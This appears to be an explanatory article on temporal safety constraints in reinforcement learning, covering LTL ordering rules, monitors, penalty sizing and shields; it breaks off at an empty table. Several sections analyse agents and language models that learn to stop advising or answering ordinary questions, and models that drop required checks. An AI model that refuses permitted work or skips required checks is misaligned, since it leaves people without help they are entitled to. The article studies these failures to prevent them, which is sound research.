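# Temporal Safety Constraints in Reinforcement Learning

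## What is an ordering constraint?

A temporal safety constraint is a rule about when an agent may do something, rather than whether it may do it at all. The simplest kind is the ordering constraint, which forbids one action until another has happened. For example, a bank confirms a caller's identity before discussing the account, and a pharmacist checks a customer's other prescriptions before handing over a new one. Reinforcement learning agents need such rules too, but have particular trouble following them because training tends to favour whatever behaviour earns the most reward, and the forbidden order often earns more.

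### A learning agent with three actions

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts in an environment. At each step, the agent chooses an action, and the environment moves from its current state to a new one and returns a number called the reward. A complete run is an episode, and the sum of its rewards is the return. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, which usually assigns a probability to each available action. The agent learns by changing its policy to make the expected return as high as possible. Researchers model this as a Markov decision process (MDP). "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. This assumption causes difficulties discussed below.

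An agent that does not yet know the rewards has to explore, which means trying actions that do not currently look best. A standard method, epsilon-greedy exploration, takes a random action with some small probability epsilon and the best-looking action otherwise. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (Bacchiani, 2026), which studies the part that temporal-logic rules play in trained policies, lowers epsilon from 0.3 to 0.02 over the course of training.

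Suppose an assistant handles one patient's question per episode. It can check the patient's record, for a reward of −0.1 that reflects the effort. It can give advice, for a reward of +1, which ends the episode. Or it can end the episode without giving advice, for a reward of 0. Rewards are not discounted, so they count the same whether they come early or late. The reward for giving advice is +1 whether or not the assistant has checked the record. The safety rule is that the assistant must not give advice before checking the record.

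Advising immediately returns 1, checking and then advising returns 0.9, ending immediately returns 0, and checking and then ending returns −0.1. The best policy that follows the rule earns 0.9, but an agent guided only by the reward will skip the check and earn 1.

Exploration also causes violations. Even if the agent already prefers to check first, with epsilon at 0.3 it still picks at random on 30% of first steps. A third of those picks are "advise", so one episode in ten breaks the rule.

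### The rule as a formula

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for statements about sequences. Amir Pnueli proposed it in 1977 for verifying computer programs. An LTL formula is true or false of a trace, which here means the record of everything the agent has done and observed so far in an episode. It has the ordinary connectives (not, and, or, implies) and a few operators for time. `always p` means p holds at every step. `eventually p` means p holds at some step, now or later. `p until q` means q holds at some step and p holds at every step before it.

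The advice rule needs one more operator, W, or "weak until":

`(not advise) W check`

The formula `p W q` is shorthand for `(always p) or (p until q)`. It holds if q happens at some point and p holds at every step before it, or if q never happens and p holds throughout. The assistant must not advise before it checks, and if it never checks, it must never advise.

*Property Pattern Mappings for LTL*, a list of ready-made formulas for common requirements, includes this formula under "S precedes P". The companion page, *Precedence Property Pattern*, describes the first event as a precondition for the second and gives a typical use from concurrent software, where a system grants a resource only in response to a request.

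The same rule has a form that looks backwards:

`always (advise implies once check)`

Here `once check` holds at a step if a check happened at that step or earlier. The two formulas are equivalent. If a trace contains advice, both the weak-until and backward-looking forms require a check no later than the first piece of advice, and that check also satisfies the backward-looking form for any later advice. If the trace contains no advice, both formulas hold.

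The past form is more convenient for an agent in the middle of an episode, because the agent has only the past to go on when it chooses an action. In *Pure-Past Action Masking*, Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues use only past operators, partly because they find many rules about actions more natural to write that way. The translation also works beyond this example, since according to *Expressiveness of Extended Bounded Response LTL* (2021), the safety properties expressible in LTL with past operators are exactly those of the form "always" followed by a formula about the past.

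### What the rule leaves open

Informally, a safety property means that something bad never happens, and a liveness property means that something good eventually does. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) made this distinction exact. An execution that violates a safety property does so at an identifiable point, and no continuation can undo the violation. With a liveness property, any finite beginning of an execution can still be continued in a way that satisfies the property.

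The advice rule is a safety property because a violation, which is giving advice without an earlier check, happens at a definite step and a later check does not undo it. More generally, *Modelling Mutual Exclusion in a Process Algebra with Time-outs* (2021) proves that applying weak until to two safety properties always yields another safety property.

Alpern and Schneider use ordinary "until", often called strong until, as their example of a property that is neither pure safety nor pure liveness, and they split it into a safety part and a liveness part. For the assistant, `(not advise) until check` amounts to the weak-until rule, which is the safety part, plus the requirement `eventually check`, which is the liveness part. The following table checks four formulas against the four shortest episodes. The last formula is a "response" rule, under which advice must follow every check.

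| Episode | Return | `(not advise) W check` | `(not advise) until check` | `eventually advise` | `always (check implies eventually advise)` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| advise | 1 | broken | broken | holds | holds |
| check, advise | 0.9 | holds | holds | holds | holds |
| end | 0 | holds | broken | broken | holds |
| check, end | −0.1 | holds | holds | broken | broken |

The response rule accepts the one episode that the ordering rule is meant to prevent. The two rules are easy to confuse because both connect a check with advice.

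The third row is a problem because an assistant that ends every episode immediately never gives unchecked advice, so it satisfies the rule but is useless. This is vacuous compliance, which means satisfying a constraint by never taking the action it regulates. Rewording the safety property cannot fix this, because a safety property cannot require that anything happen.

Strong until does not remove it either. Strong until rules out ending at once, but an assistant can still satisfy it by checking and then ending without giving advice, for a return of −0.1. To force advice, the designer has to add `eventually advise`, which leaves "check, advise" as the only one of the four episodes that passes. This may be too strict, because a record can show that giving no advice is right. A designer who wants to allow that has to accept a rule that an idle assistant also satisfies.

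The same choice arises in rule languages for language models that call software tools. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) offers both kinds of rule. Its Before rule is conditional: if the agent makes a certain call, it must have made another call earlier. Its Seq rule requires the agent to make both calls, in order. An agent that does nothing therefore satisfies Before but violates Seq. However, Seq also allows some traces that Before forbids. If advice did not end the assistant's episode, for example, the trace "advise, check, advise" would satisfy Seq because it contains a check followed by advice, but it would violate Before because no check came before the first piece of advice.

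Alpern and Schneider's account of infinite executions changes slightly for episodes, because episodes end. By the last step, `eventually check` has definitely succeeded or failed. *Act for Your Duties but Maintain Your Rights* (2023) describes one way to write safety properties for finite traces, in which the formula must hold on every non-empty beginning of the trace as well as on the whole. This requirement does not change the meaning of the weak-until rule, since any beginning of a compliant episode is itself compliant. But it would require `eventually check` to be satisfied at the first step, because the shortest beginning is one step long.

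### Telling real compliance from the vacuous kind

A policy can satisfy a rule without the rule ever coming into play, and Bacchiani gives a test for this. Given a trace that satisfies the formula, the test replaces the enabling event in the formula with something that is never true. If the trace still passes, its compliance was vacuous. For the advice rule, replacing `check` in this way reduces the rule to `always not advise`. The episodes "end" and "check, end" still satisfy it, so their compliance was vacuous. The episode "check, advise" now fails, so its compliance depended on the check. A policy's vacuity score is the share of its compliant episodes that still pass after the change. An assistant that checks and advises in 60% of episodes and ends at once in the other 40% has perfect compliance and a vacuity score of 0.4.

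Trained agents do end up avoiding the situation that triggers a rule. One of Bacchiani's experiments uses Taxi, a small grid world in which the agent picks up and drops off a passenger. Bacchiani added a rule that if the taxi ever enters a maintenance-warning situation, it must later visit the maintenance location. Agents were trained under three reward schemes, with five runs each. Every learned policy completed the driving task and satisfied the rule, but none ever entered the warning situation, so the experiment didn't test whether the agents would make the required maintenance visit.

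In Taxi this did no harm to the task, because the agents could deliver the passenger without going near the trigger, but it leaves open what those agents would do if a warning appeared. Avoidance is worse for the advice assistant because the regulated action is the only one that earns reward, so avoiding it means giving up the whole job. An agent can learn to do this in ordinary training, for instance when a penalty (a negative reward for violations) discourages it from giving advice before it has learned that checking first prevents the violation.

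### The monitor

To apply the rule during an episode, a program needs a monitor, which is a small state machine that reads the trace and records what matters for the constraint, so the program does not need to store the whole trace. For the advice rule, the monitor has three states: unchecked, checked and violated.

The state machine starts in "unchecked". From there, a check moves it to "checked", advice moves it to "violated", and ending the episode leaves it in "unchecked". Once it is in "checked", the constraint can no longer be violated, so every action keeps it there. It also never leaves "violated", because a violation of a safety property can't be undone.

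On the episode "check, advise", the monitor moves from unchecked to checked and stays there, so the assistant complied. On "advise", it moves from unchecked to violated. On "end", it stays in unchecked, and the assistant complied vacuously because it never advised.

Alechina and Logan, in their lecture slides *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Shields*, call such a machine a safety automaton. It accepts a trace if and only if it visits only safe states while reading the trace. Here the safe states are unchecked and checked. *Reinforcement Learning for Task Specifications with Action-Constraints* (2022) builds its automata similarly, starting from a description of the permitted action sequences and adding one state to flag a violation.

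The past form of the rule needs only one bit of memory, updated at each step, instead of the entire history, because `once check` is true now if the assistant is checking now or if `once check` was true at the previous step. Varricchione and colleagues rely on the general version of this fact. Evaluating any formula in their past-only logic requires knowing only the current observation and which parts of the formula were true at the previous step, so the work per step grows with the length of the formula, not the length of the episode. Alechina and Logan point out that building an automaton from a forward-looking safety formula can take a number of states doubly exponential in the formula's size, but this is not a problem for a rule as short as this one.

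### Why the current observation is not enough

Whether advice is allowed depends on what has already happened. This is hard to reconcile with the Markov assumption, under which a policy can act optimally based on the current state alone.

Suppose the assistant sees only the patient's question at each step, even after it has checked the record. (If the record stayed in view after a check, the observation would show that the check had happened, and there would be no difficulty.) A memoryless policy, which depends only on the current observation, must then use the same probabilities at every step, because every step looks the same. If its probability of advising is above zero, it will sometimes advise on the first step, before any check, and break the rule. It can therefore be certain to follow the rule only by never advising, which satisfies the rule vacuously.

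Randomizing between checking and advising works poorly. A policy that checks with probability 0.9 and advises with probability 0.1 at every step still breaks the rule in one episode out of ten. It also makes nine checks per episode on average, which lowers its expected return to 0.1. Reducing the violation rate further requires even more unnecessary checks.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints* (2024) reports the same limitation in an experiment. Its method trains a model on examples of safe and unsafe behaviour to produce a running summary of the history, which the policy can use as an extra input. A conventional policy, without that summary, could not fully comply with a history-dependent constraint.

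When the rule is known in advance, the policy doesn't need to learn a summary of the history, because the monitor already provides the right one. The policy can take both the observation and the monitor's state as input. Before any violation, the assistant can then distinguish (question, unchecked) from (question, checked). A policy that checks in the first situation and advises in the second earns 0.9 and never breaks the rule.

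This general construction is called a product MDP. *LANTERN* (2026), a paper on transfer between reinforcement-learning tasks, gives a standard version. Write s for the environment's state and ω for the automaton's. Under action a, the probability of moving from (s, ω) to (s′, ω′) is the ordinary probability of moving from s to s′ if ω′ is the state the automaton reaches from ω when it reads the label of s′, and zero otherwise. The automaton therefore adds no randomness. For the assistant, the monitor reads the action instead. Either way, the result is an ordinary MDP, so standard learning methods apply again. Implementers can get the timing wrong. When a rule refers to labels on states, the monitor has to read the label of the state the agent has just reached, not the one it is leaving, as Bacchiani notes.

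The pair gives the agent the information it needs to comply, but no incentive to do so. Advising from (question, unchecked) still yields a return of 1, compared with 0.9 for the permitted route, so a designer who wants compliance has to add a penalty or a shield, which is a component outside the learner that prevents the forbidden action.

### Variants that matter in practice

Real rules are seldom as bare as "no advice before a check". Most of the complications change what the monitor has to record.

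Consider first an assistant that sees several patients in one episode. The plain formula is now too weak. *Precedence Property Pattern* warns that the pattern does not require a separate enabling event for each later action, so a single check unlocks advice for good. Having looked at Anna's record, the assistant could advise Ben. The repair is to attach the patient to both actions and to require, for every patient p:

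`always (advise(p) implies once check(p))`

Kamath and colleagues let a rule compare the arguments of two calls. In one of their examples, an agent may read a file only if it has already opened a file with the same name. If a similar rule requires a check for each patient, the monitor needs one bit per patient to record whether that check has been done. Separate monitors for each patient need little memory, but a single state machine covering ten patients would need 1,024 states for the possible combinations of checked and unchecked patients, not counting violations.

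A check can also go stale. If someone may alter the record after the assistant has read it, "once" is the wrong operator and "since" is the right one. In the logic that Varricchione and colleagues use, `p since q` means that q happened at some point and that p has held at every step after it. The rule becomes:

`always (advise implies ((not changed) since check))`

The monitor needs a transition from "checked" back to "unchecked" that fires whenever the record changes. A check can expire after a fixed time in a similar way, except that the monitor has to count steps. In this literature's standard example of a timed rule, a controller that opens or closes the valve on a hot-water tank must then leave the valve in that position for at least three seconds to avoid wearing it out. For checks that should last for one visit instead of a number of seconds, *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL* gives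 versions of the precedence formula that apply only after one event and until another, so a designer can require a new check in every visit.

A check can fail because a record system times out or returns the wrong person's file, but a rule that requires only an attempt would still count it. The rule should require a successful result, so the trace has to include what the system returned as well as what the agent did. In a customer-service example from Kamath and colleagues, the agent may open an order only if it has already looked up the user by email, the lookup did not return an error, the user it found owns that order, and the order exists. Compliance then depends partly on the environment, because the agent can choose to make a lookup but cannot ensure that it succeeds.

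Chains of several steps are where formulas most easily come to mean something their author did not intend. Suppose the assistant must identify the patient, then check the record, then advise. The obvious move is to join two ordering constraints:

`((not advise) W check) and ((not check) W identify)`

This is stricter than it looks. It forbids any check before identification, even a harmless one that the assistant later repeats properly. The trace "check, identify, check, advise" contains the required sequence and still breaks the formula at its first step. Kamath and colleagues make the same point about their own language: joined Before rules restrict the agent more than a plain requirement that the steps occur in sequence. If only the sequence matters, the past form expresses it by nesting:

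`always (advise implies once (check and once identify))`

That formula accepts the trace above and rejects "check, identify, advise", because the only check comes before the identification. Which formula is correct depends on the hospital. One that treats opening an unidentified patient's record as a breach in itself needs the strict version, while one that cares only about the quality of the advice needs the nested version.

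## Why can penalties teach an agent to avoid the task?

The obvious way to make the assistant check first is to subtract a penalty P from its reward whenever it gives unchecked advice. "Advise" then returns 1 − P, and the returns of the other short episodes stay the same. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) describes the weight on a violation as its price. The assistant can avoid the penalty by checking first, but also by never advising.

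Penalised agents sometimes learn never to advise, either because that is the best policy available to them under the penalised reward or because training fails to find a better one. The two problems need different fixes, so it is worth working out which one has occurred.

### How large must the penalty be?

Suppose first that the policy takes the monitor's state as an input. Its return is 1 − P if it advises at once, 0.9 if it checks and then advises, and 0 if it ends without advising. If P is below 0.1, skipping the check gives the highest return. Above 0.1, checking first is optimal however large P becomes, because a policy that checks first never incurs the penalty.

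The 0.1 is simply the cost of the check. In a larger environment, the designer seldom knows the corresponding number, so researchers have looked for general bounds. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) treats each unsafe state as a trap that pays −C at every step for ever. Suppose an unsafe action leads to the trap within H steps, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ below 1. At best, the agent collects the maximum reward for H steps and −C from then on. At worst, a safe action earns the minimum reward for ever. The safe action therefore wins whenever

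`C > (r_max − r_min) / γ^H − r_max`

The longer the harm takes to arrive, the larger the penalty has to be.

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, derived a bound for undiscounted tasks in which entering an unsafe state ends the episode. It uses two properties of the environment. The diameter D is the largest expected number of steps that any policy certain to finish can take. The controllability C (a different C from the one above) is the smallest difference that switching between two policies can make to the chance of finishing safely. It is 1 in a deterministic task and shrinks towards 0 as luck takes over. Every optimal policy is as safe as possible if the reward for entering an unsafe state is below

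`(R_min − R_max) × D / C`

Before the episode ends, one policy can collect at most D × (R_max − R_min) more reward than another. The less safe policy's probability of incurring the penalty is higher by at least C, so a penalty of this size cancels any possible gain.

For the assistant, rewards run from −0.1 to 1, the slowest policy that finishes takes two steps, and C is 1. Unchecked advice must therefore earn less than −2.2, so P must exceed 3.2. That is 32 times the penalty required for this task, because the formula has to cover every task whose rewards lie in the same range.

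The formula is useful because it gives a penalty that is always enough, but it does not give the smallest such penalty. Nangue Tasse and colleagues also claim that any weaker penalty makes the optimal policy unsafe whatever the task's rewards are, which is too strong. For an assistant that can only check or advise, with P set to 1, unchecked advice earns 0, far above −2.2, yet the best policy still checks first and earns 0.9.

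The algorithm from Nangue Tasse and colleagues does not need D or C in advance. It starts with a penalty of zero, then uses a running estimate of the gap between the best and worst values the agent has seen. They tested it in a small grid with lava, where the agent earned +1 for reaching the goal, lost 0.1 per step and had a quarter of its moves replaced by random ones. Fixed penalties that were too small produced unsafe policies, and large ones slowed learning. The learned penalty balanced safety and learning speed well. In a harder simulated navigation task, averaged over ten runs, the algorithm had far fewer collisions than an unconstrained learner and two standard constrained methods. Its returns were lower, and the researchers describe the resulting policies as very risk-averse.

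An oversized penalty slows learning, but for many agents it also does much greater harm, so a cautious designer wouldn't just choose a big number.

### Without memory, giving up can be optimal

Now take away the monitor, so that every step looks the same to the assistant. Consider a policy that advises with probability a at each step and otherwise checks. It always advises eventually, which earns 1. Before that it makes (1 − a)/a checks on average, at 0.1 each. It pays the penalty only if it advises on the very first step, which happens with probability a. Its expected return is

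`1 − 0.1(1 − a)/a − aP = 1.1 − aP − 0.1/a`

Raising a causes more violations but fewer wasted checks. The derivative of the return with respect to a is −P + 0.1/a², which is zero at a = √(0.1/P). For any P of at least 0.1, this value of a gives the highest return, 1.1 − 2√(0.1P).

At P = 1, the assistant advises with probability 0.32 at each step. It breaks the rule in 32% of episodes, makes about two checks per episode on average, and gets a return of 0.47. Raising P lowers both the return and the violation rate, but the violation rate falls only with the square root of P. The return reaches zero at P = 3.025, and above that the assistant does better by ending the episode immediately.

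| Penalty P | Best return with memory | Best return without memory | Violations without memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 (skips the check) | 0.95 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 45% |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.47 | 32% |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.21 | 22% |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.005 | 18% |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0 (ends at once) | 0% |

For any fixed rate of checking, the return is linear in the probability of advising, so the agent does best by either always advising or always ending the episode early. As the penalty rises, the optimal policy therefore jumps from breaking the rule in 18% of episodes to doing nothing, and no penalty makes the agent advise and reliably check first.

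Better training cannot fix this, because a perfect optimiser would find exactly these policies. With P = 3.2, the value from the *ROSARL* bound, it would find the idle one. The solution is to give the policy the monitor's state.

### When training misses the good policy

With a memory, the assistant can reach 0.9, but it still has to learn how. A neural network uses largely the same weights to compute its action probabilities in (question, unchecked) and (question, checked), so an update that makes advice less likely in the first situation tends to make it less likely in the second.

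Suppose that early in training only 20% of the assistant's advice follows a check. Leaving aside the cost of checks already made, its advice earns on average

`0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (1 − P) = 1 − 0.8P`

The average reward for advice is negative once the penalty P exceeds 1.25, while ending earns 0. At P = 2, for example, one piece of advice in five earns +1 and the other four earn −1. If the network does not yet treat the two situations differently, the updates lower the probability of advice in both.

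Checking then loses its value too. Suppose that after a check the assistant advises with probability q and otherwise ends the episode. Checking has an expected return of q − 0.1, so once q falls below 10%, it is worse than ending immediately, and the updates make checks less likely. Eventually the assistant ends almost every episode immediately, with a return of 0. Because these returns are identical, the learner can't use them to tell which actions are better.

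Random exploration helps little. With epsilon at 0.02, an idle assistant tries unchecked advice on the first step in about one episode in 150. It tries "check, advise" in only about one episode in 22,500, because that requires two particular random actions in a row. Exploration therefore produces experience that would discourage advice 150 times as often as experience that would restore it.

A learner that stored separate values for the two situations would not have this problem, since its estimate for unchecked advice would fall while its estimate for checked advice rose. A network can also learn to separate them, but it must do so before the agent stops giving advice. One way to diagnose the failure is to start training from a policy that already checks before advising. If that policy survives under the same penalty, the reward was fine and the earlier run got stuck.

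The danger also depends on when in training the penalty is introduced. If a share f of advice follows a check, the average return from advice turns negative when the penalty P exceeds 1/(1 − f). An untrained assistant that picks each action a third of the time has f = 1/3, which gives a limit of 1.5. Once 90% of its advice follows a check, the limit rises to 10. A penalty between these limits would teach an untrained assistant to stop giving advice, but wouldn't have that effect on one that already checks first 90% of the time.

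### Language models that stop answering

The closest measured match to this trap comes from training language models to say "I don't know". In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) studied a reward of +1 for a correct answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. An ideal agent would answer whenever its chance of being right exceeded λ/(1 + λ). They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on a mixture of trivia questions it usually got right and questions it usually got wrong, chosen so that answering everything would earn a negative average reward.

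The model stopped answering the easy questions too. On 500 held-out questions from the easy group, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training updates in all three runs. The model could still answer them correctly, and was right 94–97% of the time when Che and colleagues forced it to answer.

In a control run, Che and colleagues removed the reward signal from the hard questions and kept everything else the same, including the random draws. The median probability of answering the easy questions stayed at 1.000 throughout. So the penalties on hard questions had stopped the policy from answering easy ones, much as penalties on unchecked advice can stop an agent from giving checked advice. They also proved that a policy with a separate adjustable number for each question does not collapse in this way, which suggests that the collapse requires questions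 to share parameters.

According to the analysis, the model stays stuck because the reward signal for its decision to answer is multiplied by p(1 − p), where p is the probability that it answers. This factor is close to zero when p is. Language-model training usually includes a second term that pulls the model back towards its original behaviour, and engineers rely on it to prevent this kind of drift. But in the standard version, that term is multiplied by the same factor, so it vanishes along with the reward signal. The average reward still climbs from below zero towards zero, so an engineer watching the training curve would see steady improvement.

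The collapse is not always permanent. In a single run, a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, also stopped answering by the tenth update and gave no answers for roughly 6,000 more. It then recovered, but only on some of the questions. These experiments used training mixtures built to meet the conditions for collapse. A single designated first word also determined whether the model answered or refused, so refusals in free text may behave differently.

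*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) predicts that a model will learn to avoid answering if the penalty λ for a wrong answer exceeds p/(1 − p), where p is the model's probability of answering correctly before training. This is the assistant's limit in other units, because unchecked advice earns 1 − P where a wrong answer earns −λ, so λ corresponds to P − 1. A small model that got 70.1% of grade-school maths problems right had a predicted threshold of 2.34. When the penalty was about four times the threshold, the model ended up answering at most 3% of problems in both runs. When it was about 1.25 times the threshold, the model kept answering, though this was tested in only one run.

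The second result is over the threshold, yet there was no collapse. Bottman and Oblomkov explain such cases by noting that the average return from trying is negative at first, but the model improves with practice. If its success rate rises fast enough, trying becomes worthwhile before the model stops doing it. They tested this on logic problems in which the model could either make an unsupported claim for a fixed reward or attempt a certificate that earned a reward only if it was valid. Just below the break-even point, all four runs with a real checker recovered, ending with the honest verdict on 68–85% of the relevant problems. In four matching runs, a lottery with the same average reward at the start replaced the checker, and honest verdicts fell to 1% or less. The safe option in these experiments was an unsupported claim rather than silence, but in both cases a certain reward competes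 with a skill that improves with practice.

More abstention is not always a failure. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) uses two logic puzzles to compare a model trained with no penalty for wrong answers to one trained with a penalty of 1. On one puzzle, wrong answers fell from 48.4% to 7.8% under the penalty, but abstentions rose from 0% to 70.3% and correct answers fell from about 52% to 22%. On the other, the model trained without a penalty was wrong 93.8% of the time, and accuracy rose to 42.2% with the penalty. An abstention rate alone doesn't show whether a model is avoiding mistakes or withholding answers it would have got right.

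The size of the penalty can also matter less than the designer expects. GRPO, a popular training method, samples a group of responses to the same question and scores each one by how far its reward lies from the group's average, usually divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the agent abstains in seven of eight responses and answers wrongly in the eighth. The wrong answer scores −√7, or about −2.6, whether the penalty is 1 or 100, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the penalty's size. Che and colleagues found that once answers are this rare, every penalty acts like a penalty of 1. Lowering the penalty at that stage does not undo the collapse.

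### Penalties on the check itself

For a language model that calls tools, the check is often a tool call, such as a search, a database lookup or a request for a patient's record. Developers penalise tool calls for a different reason, to save time and money. In the running example, this is like raising the penalty for a check above 0.1. If the penalty rose above 1, even an assistant with perfect memory would do better to end at once than to check and advise.

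Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Act*, warn that strong tool penalties early in training may lead models to avoid tools instead of learning when they help. The trap described above makes this plausible, but the warning concerns an earlier method, and their experiments did not test it. They did find that very large tool penalties reduced accuracy in their own method.

That method tries to penalise only needless calls. For each question the model makes 16 attempts, at least two of them with tools disabled. The share of failed attempts serves as an estimate of the question's difficulty, d. A correct attempt that makes k more calls than the most economical correct one has its reward multiplied by

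`d + (1 − d) × exp(−βk)`

where β sets the strength of the penalty. With β = 1, one extra call on a question the model gets right in 14 of 16 attempts cuts the reward by 55%. On a question it gets right only twice, the same call costs 8%. Early in training, when the model fails at most questions, the penalty is therefore weak. The accuracy curves for different values of β were indeed similar for about the first 25 steps.

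Across nine benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 7.3% higher than one trained with ordinary GRPO and made 18% fewer tool calls. The reduction came from knowledge questions, where calls fell from 2.87 to 2.08 per question, while calls on maths questions barely changed. When Chen and colleagues removed the adjusted reward, calls on one set of knowledge questions rose from 1.99 to 3.49 and the score dropped slightly. None of these results show a model abandoning its tools under a penalty, so this work does not directly test the claim that early tool penalties cause avoidance.

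Yan, Tong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Act Wisely* that penalties can also be too weak. When GRPO adds a small tool penalty to a reward for correctness, differences in correctness dominate the normalised score and the penalty has little effect, while a strong penalty suppresses calls that the model needs. They instead compare tool use only among correct answers to the same question. A wrong answer therefore never earns credit for using fewer tools, and the efficiency signal applies only once the model gets at least two attempts right. Their model used tools in 2% of cases, compared with 98% under standard GRPO, and its accuracy went up.

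Whether a low rate of tool use counts as success therefore depends on the experiment. Tool use can also fall without a penalty. In *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026), a visual-reasoning agent began by using tools in about 20% of attempts and stopped using them during ordinary reinforcement fine-tuning. An identical agent that never had tools ended up 1.1% less accurate, at 58.1%, so the early practice seems to have helped even though the agent later dropped it. Whatever its cause, this drift is a problem for an ordering constraint. If a model can answer well without checking the record, rewarding accuracy doesn't teach it to check, and advice given without that check violates the constraint even when it is accurate.

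### Raising the penalty later

An agent is most likely to learn to avoid the task early in training, so one remedy is to start with weak penalties and strengthen them gradually. Roboticists have done this for years. In *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a four-legged robot had to follow a commanded speed, with penalties on various aspects of its movement. It could learn to stand still, because doing so satisfied several of the penalties at once. To prevent this, the training process multiplied all the penalties by a factor that rose slowly from zero to one, which let the robot learn to walk in any manner before it had to improve its gait.

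Copying this schedule for the assistant would be a mistake. With no penalty at first, the assistant learns to advise immediately, so almost none of its advice follows a check. As f falls towards zero, the limit 1/(1 − f) falls towards 1. If P rises above 1 before the assistant discovers checking, the assistant still learns to avoid giving advice. The robot's penalties refined a way of walking it had already learned, whereas the assistant's penalty is meant to change its first action.

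A better starting point is a penalty between 0.1 and 1. At P = 0.5, unchecked advice earns 0.5, so the assistant keeps advising, and "check, advise" earns 0.9, so it has a reason to check before advising. P never has to rise in this small example, but a designer who does not know how much reward a check takes away might still want to raise P later as a margin of safety.

Bottman and Oblomkov's rule is to tighten the penalty only once the model's current success rate, rather than its starting rate, puts it on the right side of the threshold. On their harder logic task, a model trained first under a generous reward stayed at least 67% honest in all three runs after they switched to the harsh one. Models trained under the harsh reward from the start fell to 4–15% and recovered only to 20–47% by the end. For the assistant, the equivalent is to keep P below 1/(1 − f) as f rises. They used small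 models, and at each difficulty level they tested the schedule from a single generously trained model.

Many methods train a second network, the critic, to predict future reward. Changing the penalty during training changes the rewards the critic has to predict, and its errors can lead the policy to a poor solution. *Trajectory Optimization for Unknown Constrained Systems using Reinforcement Learning* (2019) warns that its own gradually rising collision penalty can cause this problem.

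Another approach is to penalize the agent for doing nothing. With a penalty of K for ending without advice, the early trap begins at P = (1 + K)/0.8 instead of 1.25, so K = 1 doubles the safe range of P. *Abstain-R1* (2026) tested this kind of penalty on language models. Without it, accuracy on answerable questions dropped sharply and false refusals rose. A penalty of 1 worked better than 0.5, and the model still refused unanswerable questions well. But someone must label which questions are answerable. A hospital would need similar labels for when advice was appropriate, or the penalty would push the assistant to advise when the record shows that it should not. The penalty would also do harm if the assistant had no memory, because it could then avoid the penalty only by going back to breaking the rule.

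Che and colleagues go further and remove the option to abstain during training. Their model must answer every question and report its confidence, and a confidence threshold afterwards determines which answers to release. In the small model, the share of questions answered rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. This works well for trivia, where a wrong answer during training harms nobody. An assistant could train the same way on simulated patients.

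None of these schedules is acceptable with real patients, because each lets the agent learn from its violations. *OptLayer* (2017) shows how hard it is to choose a penalty for a robot that must avoid collisions. With a penalty of 20 per collision, the robot never learned to avoid them over 15,000 training episodes. A penalty of 1,000 reduced collisions but discouraged exploration, and the robot still had to collide to learn.

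## Why can blocking actions also stall learning?

To avoid training on violations, the designer can block forbidden actions before they happen. The simplest tool is an action mask, which lists the currently forbidden actions so that software can remove them before the agent chooses. A shield also blocks actions that would make a later violation unavoidable (the next section explains how it finds them). A pre-shield removes these actions before the agent chooses, as a mask does, while a post-shield replaces a forbidden action after the agent chooses it.

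Under any of these, the assistant never gives unchecked advice, so it never receives a penalty that could discourage it from advising. Learning can still stall, because blocking the wrong action does not by itself bring the agent closer to the right one.

### What happens after a block

Suppose an untrained assistant is equally likely to check, advise or end the episode at each step. Once it has checked, no action is forbidden, and it continues until it advises or ends the episode. Those two outcomes are equally likely, and repeated checks don't change the odds, so half of the episodes that include a check lead to compliant advice.

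If a blocked action ends the episode, one first action in three leads to a check, and the chance of compliant advice is 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. This is the same as with no shield, so patients are safer but the assistant gets no extra practice. If a mask removes the blocked action, the assistant chooses between checking and ending, and the chance rises to 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. If a post-shield replaces unchecked advice with a check, two first choices in three lead to a check, and the chance is 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3.

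A block can also simply waste a turn, leaving the assistant where it was. A random assistant then tries again until it checks or ends, so its chance is still 1/4. A greedy one, which always takes the best-looking action, can get stuck. Q-learning, a standard method, shows why. It stores an estimated return Q for each action in each situation and updates it after each step:

`Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × (r + γ × max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a))`

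Here α is the learning rate, r the reward, γ the discount factor and s′ the new situation. Suppose the assistant learned without a shield that immediate advice returns 1, and a designer then adds a shield that blocks that advice and uses up the turn. Each time this happens, the reward is 0, the situation is unchanged, and "advise" still has the highest estimate. Without discounting, the bracketed term equals 0 + 1 − 1 = 0, so the estimate stays at 1 and the assistant keeps proposing the blocked action forever.

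Discounting does not reliably break the loop. With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.1, each blocked turn lowers the estimate for advice by 0.1%. An assistant whose estimate for checking was already accurate, at 0.89, would switch to checking after 117 turns. If it had never tried checking and its estimate for checking was 0, it would never switch, because the estimate for advice shrinks towards 0 without reaching it. Random exploration with ε = 0.02 breaks the loop after 75 turns on average, but half the time by ending the episode. A small penalty for each blocked proposal is a better fix because it keeps lowering the estimate for advice. Language models also repeat blocked calls, as a later section describes.

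### Longer chains

The choice of fallback matters more when the rule requires several steps. Suppose the agent must complete n steps in order, and the shield blocks each step until the agent has completed the earlier ones. The agent again picks actions at random until it completes the last step or ends the episode.

| What follows a blocked action | 2 steps | 3 steps | 5 steps | n steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
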